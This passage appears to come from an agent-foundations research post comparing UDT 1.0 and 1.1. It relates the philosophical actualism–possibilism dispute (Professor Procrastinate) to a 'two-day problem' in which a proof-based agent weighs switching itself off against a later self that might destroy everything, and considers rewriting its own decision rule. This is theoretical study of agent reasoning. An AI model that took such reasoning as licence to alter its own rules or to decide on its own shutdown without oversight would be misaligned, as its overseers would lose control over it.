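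A further assumption is that the agent's present choice does not change what it expects of its other choices. The note gives an example where this fails. Action A yields 0.9 if the agent's other choice is good and 0.2 if it is bad, while action B yields 0.8 or 0.1. A is better by 0.1 in both cases. But suppose the agent expects the other choice to be bad if it takes A and good if it takes B. It then values A at 0.2 and B at 0.8, so it takes B, the worse action.

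The agent does not need this assumption if it commits itself to trying every combination of choices infinitely often, though ever more rarely. It can test harmless equivalents of permanent changes instead of making them. For example, it could learn the value of being switched off by staying idle for a while. But in the two-day problem it would also have to try the combination of continuing and then destroying everything, so this kind of learning is unsuitable where one mistake would be catastrophic.

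The note leaves open what happens if the successor has separate beliefs, and suggests that communication between the agent and its successor might help. Demski had begun work on this idea in 2025. His *Communication & Trust Writing Notes* (2025) recounts that Scott Garrabrant suggested improving the tiling theorems by letting separate instances of a UDT agent communicate. Demski's first informal proof was wrong, and he restarted the formal version several times.

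### Predicting later acts or planning them

A UDT 1.0 agent predicts its own other choices, while a UDT 1.1 agent includes them in a plan. Moral philosophers have long disagreed about the same issue, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* describes as whether facts about how a person would freely act help determine what that person ought to do.

The best-known example comes from *Oughts, options, and actualism* (Jackson and Pargetter, 1986). Professor Procrastinate is asked to review a book. It would be best if he accepted and wrote the review, and he can do both. But if he accepted, he would keep putting it off and never write it. That would be worse than declining, which would let someone else review the book.

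In Louise's summary, possibilists judge an option by the best outcome it could have, while actualists judge it by the outcome it would actually have. Possibilists therefore conclude that Procrastinate ought to accept, and actualists conclude that he ought to decline.

Jackson and Pargetter defended actualism, which implies that Procrastinate ought to decline if the options are to accept or decline. If the options include accepting *and* writing, it implies that he ought to do that. Awkwardly, he cannot follow both verdicts. In a passage that *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes, Jackson and Pargetter reply that he can still do everything he ought. If he accepted and wrote the review, it would no longer be true that he would fail to write it, so he would have had no duty to decline.

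They also separate how to evaluate an option from which options to compare, a distinction that *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) discusses. Whether Procrastinate should accept and what he should do over the coming months are different questions, and each requires its own list of options.

Possibilists object that actualism lets Procrastinate use his own laziness as an excuse. His friends may be right to advise him to decline, but he may still have a duty to accept and write. Actualists can answer that if he accepts, he will not write, which is the worst result. An intermediate view, securitism, considers only the later acts that a person can ensure now. Under this view, Procrastinate should accept if he could form a resolution today to write that he would keep, and decline otherwise.

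In the two-day problem, an agent faces a similar choice. If it continues, it will either do good or destroy everything on day 2, and it knows the probability of each.

| How the agent values continuing | Chance of destruction 1 in 100,000 | Chance of destruction 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| By predicting its later act | About 90, so it continues | About −900, so it stops |
| By planning to do good | 100, so it continues | 100, so it continues |
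| By its provable lower bound | −1,000,000, so it stops | −1,000,000, so it stops |

The proof-based agent considers the worst act by its later self that it cannot rule out. It is therefore neither an actualist, who considers what the later self would do, nor a possibilist, who considers the best the later self could do. If the later self would do good, actualists and possibilists agree that the agent should continue.

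They disagree in the right-hand column, and I think the answer depends on the source of the risk. In the example with the red and green buttons, both presses come from the same reasoning. An agent that plans to press green can expect to reach the same plan on its second turn, so planning works and predicting red only creates the problem. But if the 1 in 1,000 chance comes from a hardware fault, planning to do good does not reduce the risk, and the agent should stop.

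The original two-day agent has a different problem, because its later self would destroy everything by following its rule correctly, though only if PA were inconsistent. Planning to do good does not help if the agent keeps that rule. On day 1, it would have to replace the rule with an instruction to do good on day 2, which would also satisfy a securitist. Continuing would then provably yield 100, so the agent would have no need to switch itself off.

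But, as with checking the good option first, this works only if the agent already knows which option is good or has a simple test for recognising it. If finding the right action will take a day's thought, today the agent can only plan to think and then act on the result, so it has to predict how good its later judgement will be.
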